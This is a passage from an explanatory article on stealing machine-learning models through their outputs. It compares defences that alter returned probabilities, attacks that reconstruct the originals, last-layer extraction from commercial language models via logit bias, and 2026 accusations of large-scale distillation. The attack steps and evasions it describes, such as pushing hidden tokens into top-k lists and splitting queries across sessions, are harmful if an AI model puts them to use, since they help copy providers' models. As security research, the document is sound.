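λ(x) = the smallest value of (gapⱼ − m)/cⱼ over all rivals with cⱼ > 0

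If this is negative, the service uses zero, and it never goes above the owner's chosen λ. If the alteration would not shrink the margin over any other class, the service uses λ. Labels never change, because the margin over class j after the alteration is gapⱼ − λ(x)cⱼ, which is at least m whenever the original margin was. The service does not alter inputs that start with a smaller margin.

The product review shows how this works. Its logits of 3, 1 and −1 give margins of 2 over neutral and 4 over negative. Suppose that the two proxy copies give penalties of −1 for positive, +1 for neutral and +9 for negative. The penalty closes the margin over neutral at a rate of 1 − (−1) = 2, and the margin over negative at a rate of 9 − (−1) = 10. The limits are

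neutral: (2 − 0.05)/2 = 0.975

negative: (4 − 0.05)/10 = 0.395

so λ(x) is 0.395, even if the owner has asked for 0.5. The log-scores become 3 − 0.395 = 2.605, 1 + 0.395 = 1.395 and −1 + 3.555 = 2.555, and softmax turns them into the third row:

| | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.8668 | 0.1173 | 0.0159 |
| Penalty at λ = 0.5, without the limit | 0.2447 | 0.0900 | 0.6652 |
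| ADS-C, with λ(x) = 0.395 | 0.4446 | 0.1326 | 0.4229 |

The limit keeps the probability of "positive" slightly above that of "negative" for a favourable review that the service would otherwise label negative. A substitute trained on this answer still learns that the review is almost as likely to be negative as positive.

### What happened to the copies

Ullah and Khojasteh trained copies on 50,000 answers for each CIFAR dataset and 100,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. The table shows accuracy with λ = 3:

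| Target's task | Target | Copy, no defence | Copy, ADS-C | Points lost | Copy, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 71.23% | 47.34% | 29.95% | 17.4 | 47.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.70% | 81.44% | 51.80% | 29.6 | 81.55% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 80.07% | 47.84% | 34.51% | 13.3 | not reported |

The service's labels were as accurate as before. Without a separate limit for each input, a penalty that did the same damage would have lowered the service's accuracy by 22 to 33 points. The copies' agreement with the service also fell, from 49% to 31% on CIFAR-100 and from 83% to 52% on CIFAR-10.

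These losses apply to an attacker who trains on the returned vector exactly as given. As Ullah and Khojasteh emphasise, the altered probabilities are worse training data than the labels that come with them, by 17.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 29.7 on CIFAR-10. But the defence has no effect on an attacker who discards the probabilities and keeps only the top-1 label, as the last column shows.

In these experiments, the attacker had little to gain from the probabilities, because without a defence, copies trained on full vectors and on labels were equally accurate to within half a point. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, full vectors raised accuracy by 4 to 12 points. One likely reason is that Ullah and Khojasteh's attacker sent the target's own training images, on which a classifier tends to be most confident. Public photographs from outside the task would probably produce less confident answers,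 with more information in the probabilities of the other classes. ADS-C still needs to be tested against an attacker who sends such photographs.

The copies were also weak even without the defence. On CIFAR-100, the copy of the undefended model was 24 points less accurate than its target, partly because it was a small network trained from scratch on unvaried images. The experiments don't show whether a stronger copy would be harder to mislead or would learn the false pattern more thoroughly.

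Ullah and Khojasteh describe ADS-C as, to their knowledge, the first defence of its kind for classifiers with no loss of usefulness. That claim is too strong about labels, since MAD-argmax already required an unchanged label in 2019. ADS-C contributes an easily computed formula for the largest safe strength and a much clearer account of why a single strength fails.

Another version of the defense can hurt a label-only attacker. It ignores the limit for a fixed 10% of inputs, chosen at random, so it returns some wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the label-only copy's accuracy from 47.0% to 38.5% and the service's own accuracy by 6.4 points. On CIFAR-10, both lost about 8 points. The service loses roughly as much accuracy as the copy, and an owner could get a similar result by offering a less accurate model.

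### What happens to the confidence scores

ADS-C can make the scores nearly useless even when every label is right. At λ = 3, the penalty without a limit lowered the CIFAR-10 service's accuracy by 77.6 points, so it must have changed the label on at least 77.6% of the test images. ADS-C's limit applies to each of those images and leaves the top class with a margin of at most 0.05 over its closest rival. The top class is then at most 1.05 times as probable as the rival, and its score cannot exceed 0.513.

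A typical CIFAR-10 image, which the target classified with more than 99.999% confidence, would therefore get a score of about one half, as would many harder images. The shop from the first section, which automatically answers only reviews that score above 0.95, would have to send almost every review to staff. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the scores would no longer separate easy cases from hard ones.

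The original scores were not perfectly calibrated either. A CIFAR-10 target that is 92.7% accurate should be almost certain about half of its answers only if it gets practically all of those right. But a customer can correct ordinary overconfidence by checking the scores against known answers, if higher scores still go with more reliable labels. ADS-C removes much of that relationship. A milder setting would preserve more of it, but at λ = 1, where the copies lost 10 points on CIFAR-100 and 17 on CIFAR-10, about half of the answers would already reach the limit.

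Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge that the defence harms customers who use the whole probability vector, for example to calculate risks. They argue that it mostly harms attackers, because an honest customer of a classification service reads the label. But customers who read only the label would lose nothing if the service left out the probabilities.

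## Can an attacker undo or sidestep the altered probabilities?

An attacker who suspects that a service alters its probabilities can try to work out the original vector, or can ignore the probabilities and train on the top-1 label. At least one of these works well against most published defences.

### Reversing a fixed change

The simplest alteration is to raise the temperature, T, which flattens the vector without changing the order of the classes. With T = 4, the product review's probabilities of 0.8668, 0.1173 and 0.0159 become 0.5065, 0.3072 and 0.1863. The answer looks much less certain, but an attacker who knows T can reverse the change:

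yₖ = (ỹₖ)^T / Σⱼ (ỹⱼ)^T

Raising the three returned numbers to the fourth power and rescaling them recovers the original 0.8668, 0.1173 and 0.0159. An attacker who guesses T wrongly still gets useful vectors, because the error multiplies every difference between logits by the same factor. The copy would be overconfident or underconfident, but its labels could be just as accurate.

An attacker who knows a fixed alteration can undo it if it never turns two different probability vectors into the same answer. To hide the original vector, a defence has to give the same answer for many different vectors or use something the attacker does not know.

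### Training a network to restore the vector

The reverse sigmoid sometimes gives nearly the same answer for different vectors, so an attacker has to estimate the original. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *D-DAE*, designed an attack that does this even when the copier does not know which defence the service uses. It has four steps:

1. Use classifiers trained for the purpose to identify the defence.
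2. Train several small "shadow" models, whose true probability vectors the attacker can see.
3. Apply the defence to these vectors and train a network to turn the altered versions back into the originals.
4. Run the service's answers through this network and train the substitute on the results.

The shadow models take computing power but no queries to the service. Tang and colleagues, who proposed ModelGuard, rebuilt the attack to test defences but left out the first step because they assumed the attacker already knew the defence. Their 20 shadow models each classified 50,000 public images, which gave a million pairs of altered and original vectors for training the restoring network.

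### Averaging the vectors that fit

Tang and colleagues also worked out the best possible reconstruction, which they call the Bayes attack. If Ỹ is what the service returned and Y is the original, the attacker calculates

Ŷ = E[Y | Ỹ]

An attacker can estimate the original probability vector by averaging all the vectors that could have produced the service's answer, weighted by how likely each one is. No other estimate has a lower expected squared error. To compute this average, the attacker applies the defence to many possible vectors, stores the results in a lookup table, and averages the vectors whose altered versions match the answer.

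Suppose the service uses the reverse sigmoid with the settings from the previous section (β = 1 and γ = 0.2) and rounds to two decimals. A tiny lookup table might look like this:

| Possible original | Answer after the defence |
|---|---|
| (0.8668, 0.1173, 0.0159) | (0.64, 0.18, 0.18) |
| (0.8668, 0.0159, 0.1173) | (0.64, 0.18, 0.18) |
| (0.8668, 0.0666, 0.0666) | (0.66, 0.17, 0.17) |
| (0.8000, 0.1500, 0.0500) | (0.63, 0.20, 0.17) |

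An attacker who receives (0.64, 0.18, 0.18) averages the first two rows and gets (0.8668, 0.0666, 0.0666). This recovers the score for "positive" but doesn't show which class came second. The total error falls from 0.45 to 0.10. Without rounding, the service would return 0.1804 for neutral and 0.1757 for negative, so only the first row would match and the attacker would recover the whole vector.

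A complete table would be too large to build, so Tang and colleagues tested a partial version with a million entries. They drew 20 candidates near each of the 50,000 true vectors, which a real attacker would not have. They argue that this is acceptable because the attacker does not know which candidates belong to which image, and because the candidates are spread out. But the spread they chose is narrow. For a classifier with 256 classes, the candidates for a true probability of 0.5 have a standard deviation of about 0.011. The partial attack may therefore be stronger than any a real attacker could carry out.

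### How the defences held up

Tang and colleagues sent 50,000 public photographs to each of four image classifiers. They limited the total change to about 1 where they could control it, and every defence except adaptive misinformation kept the top-1 label. The table shows the accuracy of copies of a classifier with 256 classes of everyday objects, which was itself 85.67% accurate. The last column gives the best result from any attack they tried:

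| Defence | Trained on returned vectors | Trained on top-1 labels | D-DAE | Partial Bayes | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.00% | 72.47% | 83.00% | 83.00% | 83.00% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 76.92% | 72.47% | 80.76% | 82.81% | 82.81% |
| MAD | 66.20% | 72.47% | 80.16% | 82.80% | 82.80% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 76.22% | 67.20% | 77.38% | 82.78% | 82.78% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.02% | 72.47% | 50.97% | 80.83% | 80.83% |
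| ModelGuard-S | 71.72% | 72.47% | 74.28% | 75.17% | 75.17% |
| Only labels returned | 72.47% | 72.47% | 73.23% | 68.31% | 75.81% |

MAD, which turns the attacker's training updates in the wrong direction, lowered a naive copier's score by 17 points. The D-DAE attack recovered 14 of those points, so this defence fails even when the attacker lacks the privileged lookup table.

The result for adaptive misinformation is less convincing. This defence's misleading answers should contain little information about the original vector, but the partial Bayes attack recovered almost everything. This is probably because a match in the table led to candidates that Tang and colleagues had sampled around the true vector for the same image. D-DAE, which did not use the table, improved the copy by only about one point.

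ModelGuard has two versions. ModelGuard-W assumes that the attacker will use the answers more or less as returned, and it did the most damage to naive copiers. It did far worse against the partial Bayes attack. ModelGuard-S gives up some of that damage in exchange for answers that are hard to reverse. It keeps a list of stored vectors for each label and handles a new answer as follows:

1. Find the first stored vector with the same label whose total difference from the new answer is within the owner's limit.
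2. Return that stored vector instead of the new answer.
3. If there is none, return the new answer unchanged and add it to the end of the list.

Many different original vectors therefore produce the same response, and the attacker can do no better than estimate their average. Tang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of any reconstruction, and this bound rises with the uncertainty left after the attacker sees the responses. However, the bound applies to the recovered vectors, not to the accuracy of a copy trained on them.

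Using the first suitable vector instead of the closest one keeps answers consistent. If the service chose the closest, a repeated query could get a different answer after the list had grown. In a test of that version, between 393 and 2,443 of the 50,000 answers changed when the attacker repeated the queries, and averaging the two answers brought the attacker closer to the original probabilities.

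### The limit set by the label

ModelGuard-S offered about as much protection as returning only labels, and no defence that preserves labels can do better. Let A(original), A(altered) and A(label) be the highest accuracy an attacker can reach with the same queries from each kind of answer. The attacker can always extract the correct top-1 label from the altered vector, so

A(altered) ≥ A(label)

The benefit of the defence is the accuracy it takes away from the copy, so

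A(original) − A(altered) ≤ A(original) − A(label)

The most that a label-preserving defence can achieve is therefore the gap between full-vector and label-only attacks. The next table estimates this gap from the best attacks that Tang and colleagues tried:

| Target's task | No defence | Only labels returned | Largest possible benefit | ModelGuard-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 256 classes | 83.00% | 75.81% | 7.2 points | 75.17% |
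| Bird species, 200 classes | 71.28% | 53.33% | 18.0 points | 55.56% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 65.96% | 61.19% | 4.8 points | 59.74% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 87.86% | 86.16% | 1.7 points | 85.36% |

The attacks tested on ModelGuard-S were not the best available, which is why it appears to beat the limit on three tasks, by 0.6 to 1.5 points. The strongest attack on the labels-only service averaged the labels for several altered versions of each photograph. An attacker could get the same labels from ModelGuard-S and build the same copy, but Tang and colleagues did not test this.

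The limit depends on the task and the number of queries. A defence can still be useful for the bird classifier, but there is almost no room for improvement on the ten-class model, where Tang and colleagues conclude that no label-preserving defence works well. In the ADS-C experiments, labels and full vectors produced equally good copies, so a label-preserving defence could have helped very little.

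An attacker does not need to know whether the service alters its probabilities. They can set aside some of their queries, train one copy of the model on the probability vectors for the rest and another on the labels, and keep the copy that agrees more often with the service's labels on the queries set aside.

The reason to choose ModelGuard-S over returning only a label is therefore the extra information it gives customers, not better protection. Tang and colleagues tested whether the top score could still separate ordinary images from unusual ones. When the probabilities were changed by a total of up to 0.75, an ordinary image got a higher top score than an unusual one at least 80% of the time. With only a label, the rate is 50%, the same as guessing.

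### When the defence changes labels too

A defence can get past this limit by returning some wrong labels, which also reach honest customers. QUEEN does this when a customer's queries look too revealing. If q is the owner's estimate of the substitute's current answer, QUEEN aims to return

ỹ = 2q − y

Returning ỹ = 2q − y instead of y changes the gradient for the substitute's logits from q − y to q − (2q − y) = −(q − y), the exact opposite. For the product review, with the substitute's guess of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 from earlier, QUEEN would return about 0.33, 0.08 and 0.58, and the label would change from positive to negative. An attacker who knew q could calculate y = 2q − ỹ, but q comes from models that the owner trains on private data.

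Chen and colleagues, who designed QUEEN, tested it with 50,000 public photographs and the same kinds of attack that Tang and colleagues had used:

| Target's task | Trained on returned vectors | Trained on top-1 labels | Best attack | Only labels returned, best attack | Accuracy lost by the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 10.00% | 81.17% | 84.24% | 85.24% | 2.7 points |
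| Small photographs, 100 classes | 1.00% | 53.47% | 58.37% | 61.43% | 1.9 points |
| Bird species | 0.50% | 69.88% | 70.19% | 76.51% | 1.7 points |
| Everyday objects | 0.39% | 69.41% | 72.44% | 76.04% | 3.7 points |

Copies trained on the altered probabilities did no better than guessing. An attacker could undo most of this damage by discarding the probabilities, and attacks that tried to restore the original probabilities did slightly better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that QUEEN offers limited protection if the restoring network gets the top class right.

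QUEEN lowered the best copy's accuracy by 1 to 6 points more than returning unaltered labels did. For the bird classifier, the service's own accuracy fell by less than two points, which some owners might accept. For the ten-class model and the everyday-object classifier, the service lost at least as much accuracy as the copy did.

Flipping labels at random is a worse trade-off. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested it on neural networks that classify the points in a graph, such as users of a social network or papers that cite each other. The service returned only labels and flipped 10% of them.

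This attacker needs very few queries because most of the substitute model needs no training on the service's answers. For large graphs, the attacker uses a network with random weights to turn each point and its connections into a list of numbers. The attacker then groups these lists into as many clusters as there are queries, asks about the point nearest each cluster's centre, and trains only a small final classifier on the answers.

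The table shows accuracy with 100 queries. The third column is an estimate, which assumes that every flip of a correct label makes it wrong and ignores the few wrong labels that a flip might correct:

| Dataset | Service without flips | Service with 10% flips (estimate) | Copy without flips | Copy with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 94.8% | 85% | 82.5% | 79.1% |
| CS | 93.9% | 85% | 78.4% | 77.9% |
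| Physics | 96.0% | 86% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| Photo | 93.0% | 84% | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| WikiCS | 72.5% | 65% | 65.5% | 62.7% |

Honest customers would lose 7 to 10 points of accuracy, while the copies lost 0.5 to 4.3 points. On Physics, the copy would be more accurate than the original service, because training averages out random mistakes that customers receive uncorrected.

The copies' agreement with the target fell further, by 8 to 12 points on four of the five datasets. This may be because Podhajski and colleagues compared the copies with the flipped answers, in which case even a perfect copy would score only about 90%.

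Flipped answers harm the copy more when the attacker has very few queries. On Pubmed, a smaller graph of medical papers, the attacker had ten queries, so on average one answer was wrong. The copy's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 57.2%, about the same drop that honest customers would see.

Wrong labels can be more efficient if the service gives them mainly to attackers. In tests by Tang and colleagues, adaptive misinformation lowered the accuracy of label-only copies of the bird classifier from 49.10% to 27.27%, while the service lost only one percentage point. But the attacker could do better by using the misleading probability vectors. Excluding the two attacks that relied on the privileged table, the best copy reached 52.09%, about the same as when the service returned only labels.

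### What a fair test requires

A defence should withstand an attacker who knows how it works, because owners cannot count on keeping a published method secret. But the owner can still keep some of the numbers it uses private, such as the random weights of MAD's stand-in network. Tang and colleagues let the attacker reproduce each alteration exactly, so they may have underestimated how well MAD works when those weights are secret.

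The test should also include several sources of queries. Against MAD, a naive copy of the everyday-objects classifier was 8.48% accurate when the attacker queried with altered versions of 1,000 starting images, but 66.20% accurate when the attacker used public photographs. Testing only the altered images would have suggested that MAD prevents almost all copying.

Testing a defence against one recovery method is also not enough. Against ModelGuard-W, D-DAE produced worse copies than naive training did, while the partial Bayes attack produced much better ones. Results for the same attack can also vary between research groups. Averaging the answers for altered versions of each photograph gave Tang and colleagues an 87.86% accurate copy of an undefended ten-class model, but gave Chen and colleagues only 65.43% on the same task. A badly tuned attack makes every defence look stronger, so the fairest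 figure is the accuracy of the best copy produced by any of the attacks. Researchers should report it alongside the service's own accuracy and the result when the service returns only labels.

*Model Privacy* (2025) is more theoretical and judges a defence by its worst-case guarantee against attackers whose methods the model owner does not know. It applies this standard to four kinds of learning algorithm, including neural networks.

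Few defences have been tested in a way that comes close to this standard. Two comparisons, one by Tang and colleagues and one by Chen and colleagues, cover the reverse sigmoid, MAD, adaptive misinformation, rounding and ModelGuard-W. Both use informed attackers, two sources of queries and several recovery methods. Chen and colleagues confirmed that the partial Bayes attack can largely defeat ModelGuard-W, but they did not test ModelGuard-S, which Tang and colleagues recommend against strong attackers. Each group also tested its own defence, so ModelGuard-S and QUEEN still need independent tests. Podhajski and colleagues had no defence of their own, but they tested only random flips.

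Neither comparison includes GRAD² or ADS-C, and both cover only image classifiers. They also don't test an attacker who has unlabelled images from the target's own task. This omission could matter most for QUEEN and adaptive misinformation, because they treat queries differently depending on how those queries relate to the training data.

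## What happens when a language model returns token probabilities?

A language model works much like a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens, each a word or part of a word. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary. For each prompt, the model computes a logit for every token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The service picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

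Services that reveal these numbers usually return their logarithms, the log-probabilities. Suppose a toy model knows only four tokens and gives them these scores for some prompt:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.087 | −2.44 |
| dog | 2 | 0.237 | −1.44 |
| fish | 3 | 0.644 | −0.44 |
| bird | 0 | 0.032 | −3.44 |

Each log-probability is the logit minus 3.44, a constant that the customer cannot work out.

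A language model's vocabulary is far larger than most classifiers' lists of classes. The BERT classifiers that Krishna and colleagues copied chose between two or three answers. OpenAI's models have vocabularies of over 100,000 tokens, according to *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024). At four bytes per number, a vector of 100,000 probabilities takes up 400 kilobytes for every token the model writes, or 200 megabytes for a 500-token answer. This is probably one reason services return only a top-k list, such as the five most probable tokens.

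### Why the vectors reveal the last layer

A top-five list hides almost the whole vector, but it can still give away part of the model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used such lists to extract the last layer of commercial language models. (This is separate from the label-only attack on small networks by another team that Carlini led.)

Before it produces any logits, a language model condenses the prompt into a list of h numbers, g. The number h is the model's hidden width, for example 4,096 in the smallest LLaMA model. The last layer is a matrix W with one row of h weights for each token, and it computes the logits as

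z = Wg

LLaMA computes the logits for its 32,000-token vocabulary from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so the logits cannot vary independently. Every logit vector lies in a subspace with at most h dimensions, where h is the size of the hidden state, just as every point on a tabletop lies in a two-dimensional plane within a three-dimensional room.

The toy model has a width of 2. The next table shows its last layer, which the attacker cannot see, and its logits for three prompts:

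| Token | Hidden weights | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| bird | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The vector for prompt C is exactly B minus A. Any further prompt would also give a combination of A and B, so the attacker learns that the width is 2 by counting the vectors that are not combinations of earlier ones.

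The columns for A and B also reveal most of the last layer. In both, the number for "fish" is the sum of the numbers for "cat" and "dog", and the number for "bird" is twice the number for "cat" minus the number for "dog". The hidden weights follow the same pattern. The attacker has recovered W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. No number of queries can determine that matrix, because the rest of the model could compensate for any change in it. For the smallest LLaMA model, the last layer has 131 million weights and the unknown matrix has about 17 million entries.

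If the service returns log-probabilities, the attacker can remove the unknown constant by subtracting each vector's average from its entries. Finlayson and colleagues prove that the resulting vectors still lie in a subspace with at most h dimensions.

Computers round their calculations, so new vectors never fit the pattern perfectly. The attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition, which measures how much the vectors vary in each independent direction, and looks for the point where the variation suddenly drops to almost nothing. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. Carlini and colleagues tested six open models and estimated the width to within one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 and found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

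### Rebuilding the vector from a top-five list

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned all the logits. But several services let customers encourage or discourage particular words by setting a logit bias, a number that the service adds to a chosen token's logit before softmax. OpenAI allowed biases between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens.

An attacker can use the bias to push hidden tokens into the list. Suppose the toy service shows only the top two tokens, which are "fish" and "dog" for prompt A. The attacker adds 10 to the logit for "bird", and the service returns log-probabilities of −0.0014 for "bird" and −7.0014 for "fish". Subtracting the bias of 10 from the difference of 7 gives −3, so the original logit for "bird" was 3 below the one for "fish".

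With a top-five list, one place goes to the reference token and the other four reveal new logits. Recovering each vector therefore takes about 25,000 queries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. To find only the width h, the attacker needs only the logits of slightly more than h tokens for slightly more than h prompts.

After collecting enough vectors to describe the subspace, an attacker can obtain each new one with far fewer queries. In the toy model, logits of 2 for "cat" and 2 for "dog" imply 4 for "fish" and 2 for "bird". Finlayson and colleagues estimate that for a model with a width of 4,096, this shortcut reduces the number of queries needed for a full vector from at least 20,000 to about 800. This could help an attacker who wants to train a substitute on whole vectors, although 800 queries for the probabilities of a single token is still a lot.

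### What the attack found and cost

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models in early 2024. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked them not to publish two of them. They extracted the whole last layer only from ada and babbage, and estimated the cost for the other three:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
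|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson and colleagues independently applied the same idea to another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. Across nearly 6,000 output vectors, the variation dropped between dimensions 4,600 and 4,650. They guess that the true width is 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and a few hundred faulty answers would make the estimate too high. They also suggest that the model has around 7 billion active parameters, as other models of that width do. This estimate is much weaker, because the parameter count also depends on the number of layers, which the answers don't reveal.

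Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last layer, and no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers. A competitor could not run the model with what the attack extracts. Finlayson and colleagues even see a benefit to customers, who could use the subspace as a signature of the model to check whether a provider had quietly replaced or retrained it.

### What providers changed

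After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already blocked a cheaper method in 2023, when it stopped returning log-probabilities for the tokens in a customer's prompt.

The attack depends on combining log-probabilities with logit bias, so a provider can defend against it by allowing either one in a query but not both. This makes the attack roughly ten times as expensive but doesn't stop it, because an attacker who sees only the chosen token can still raise the bias on another token until the model chooses that one instead. In the toy model, "bird" overtakes "fish" when the bias passes 3, which reveals the same difference as before. The best attack of this kind needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available.

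Removing logit bias is more effective. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full vectors without logit bias, but customers would lose a useful control. Carlini and colleagues suggest letting customers block tokens instead, which would preserve some of its usefulness and still prevent their attack. A provider could also disguise the width of the hidden state by adding extra random numbers to it and matching columns to the last layer. In one demonstration, this made GPT-2 Small's hidden state appear to have 1,024 numbers instead of 768.

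These restrictions date from early 2024. Providers have released many models since then, and readers would need to consult a provider's current documentation to determine which of them return log-probabilities and how many per token.

### Copying from text alone

Hiding every probability would stop an attacker from extracting the model's last layer, but not from training a substitute model. Each token in an answer is a label for the text before it, so a 500-token answer gives the attacker 500 training examples.

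These labels are also more informative than a classifier's top-1 label, because the service usually picks tokens at random. If an attacker sent prompt A 1,000 times, the toy model would return "fish" about 644 times, "dog" 237 times, "cat" 87 times and "bird" 32 times. On average, training on these tokens moves the substitute's logits in the same direction as training on the full probability vector. As with noisy probabilities, though, the attacker needs more answers.

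In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) copied OpenAI's gpt-4.1 using only its text output. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, on gpt-4.1's answers. On medical exam questions, the trained model's answers matched gpt-4.1's 62.3% of the time after 500 queries and 68.5% after 1,000. Part of that agreement comes from Llama's existing medical knowledge, but the improvement from 500 to 1,000 queries comes from the extra text.

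Some models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These chains are especially useful to someone trying to copy the model because they include the steps for solving a problem as well as the result. Providers therefore have to decide how much of the reasoning to show.

### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying abilities from its Claude models. It alleged that they had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account.

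Other American developers have made similar claims. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini models.

The US government has since made the same accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that a White House memo in April blamed mostly China-based actors. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. WaterISAC's summary for water utilities, *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), lists Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI among the accused, along with the three companies Anthropic had named. CyberScoop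 quotes the agencies' claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

These claims come from competitors of the accused companies and from the government of the competitors' country. The number of exchanges also does not measure how much they improved anyone's model. DeepSeek had faced a similar accusation in early 2025. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a *Nature* paper by DeepSeek's own researchers and a *Nature* news article rebutted it, but that the allegations resurfaced in 2026.

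People also disagree about what counts as wrongdoing. Fortune (2026) asked where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate method but complains that the accused companies used false accounts and broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

### Choosing tokens that mislead a copier

In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) try to make generated text bad training material. They add a term to the log-probability of each possible next token before the service picks one. The term is high for tokens that would make a proxy student worse at a chosen task, such as solving maths problems. If the term were 2 for "cat" in prompt A and 0 for every other token, the toy service would write "cat" 41% of the time instead of 9%. Ullah and Khojasteh later adapted the method to classifiers as ADS-C.

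An attacker copying a classifier sees every altered probability, but one who sees only a language model's text gets just the tokens that the service picked, so the misleading signal builds up gradually over many tokens. The service also has to run two copies of the proxy for each token. In the experiments, the proxy had 3 billion parameters and the target 7 billion, so the defence nearly doubled the computing needed. The same proxy would add proportionally less computing to a large commercial model.

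Savani and colleagues trained a Llama substitute with 3 billion parameters on the target's written solutions to maths problems. The proxy came from a different model family, Qwen, so the defence did not depend on knowing the attacker's model. With the defence set so that the target still solved 70% of the problems, the substitute performed worse than it had before training on the target's text. Raising the temperature could do the same damage, but only once the target's own accuracy had fallen to 20%.

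The accuracy figures do not measure how much the defence harms the text for readers. Savani and colleagues published some of the protected solutions. In one, from a setting with 70.8% accuracy, the model repeated the words "fiber" and "drinks", wrote that its main role was to provide a kind of web request, and then solved the problem correctly. In another, at 82.0%, the reasoning was readable, but the answer began with "Stingy Betty". Customers would be unlikely to accept the first solution, although an accuracy test counts it as correct. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues for this reason that tests of such defences must also measure whether the text is fluent and usable.

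An alternative is to rewrite the reasoning after the model produces it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that this lowered a substitute's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to about 10%, close to random guessing. A simpler version that swapped only 30 tokens per solution had little effect.

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that antidistillation sampling would work against a serious competitor. After training on the protected text, such a competitor would probably use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training favours the attempts that succeed. They trained small substitute models on protected text and then added this step. At the defence's two milder settings, the damage almost disappeared, and the substitutes did better than a model trained with reinforcement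 learning alone, so the protected text had still helped the attacker.

Those two settings lowered the target's accuracy by 10% and 30% of its original value. Even the smaller loss would probably be too much for a commercial service. A much stronger setting caused lasting damage, but the target lost 86% of its accuracy. The experiment used one small substitute and only maths problems, so the result may differ for larger models or other tasks. Still, anyone who tests a defence immediately after distillation could badly overestimate its effectiveness.

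### Leading the attacker to useless facts

Dai and Dong's own defence, Knowledge Trap, leaves the target's answers intact and tries to waste the attacker's query budget. It targets attackers who pick out names and concepts from the last answer and then ask about the ones their substitute model has learned least about.

The owner first builds a honeypot, a collection of 1,500 linked questions and answers that are true but of little use, such as facts about the ancient theory that four bodily fluids control health. A fact qualifies only if training a test model on it changes that model's performance by no more than two points. The defence then gives each query a suspicion score based on its length, words such as "define" and "explain", and how long the session has lasted. When the score passes 0.6, the service adds a sentence mentioning a honeypot topic to its normal answer. If the attacker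 asks about that topic, the reply mentions others deeper in the honeypot.

With 500 queries, the defence lowered the substitutes' average agreement with gpt-4.1 from 44.0% to 37.8% over five medical, financial and legal tests. PRADA, the detector from the section on public images and text, lowered it only to 43.6%. In one medical test, over 90% of the queries after detection went to the honeypot. The effect was smaller in finance, where agreement on one test fell from 28.4% to 25.7%. With 1,000 queries, agreement on medical questions was 57.2%, 11.3 points lower than without the defence. At 2,000 queries, the gap narrowed to 8.1 points as the attacker began to exhaust the honeypot.

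Dai and Dong found no effect on honest customers, because none of 8,242 ordinary test questions triggered the defence. That is encouraging, but exam questions only partly represent what real customers ask. A medical student who asks for definitions all afternoon behaves much like the attacker. In a separate test of heavy legitimate users, 95% of the scores were at most 0.57, just below the threshold, but this doesn't show whether the other 5% crossed it. A student whose score did cross it might start to see references to obsolete medicine in otherwise good answers.

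The defence is also easy to weaken. Splitting 500 queries among 20 sessions reduced its effect from 8.2 points to 1.1 (±1.4), so the defence may then have had no effect. It barely affected attackers who prepared a fixed list of questions, since they never follow the links. The companies that Anthropic accused allegedly used thousands of accounts, which would make short sessions easy to arrange.

### What providers use instead

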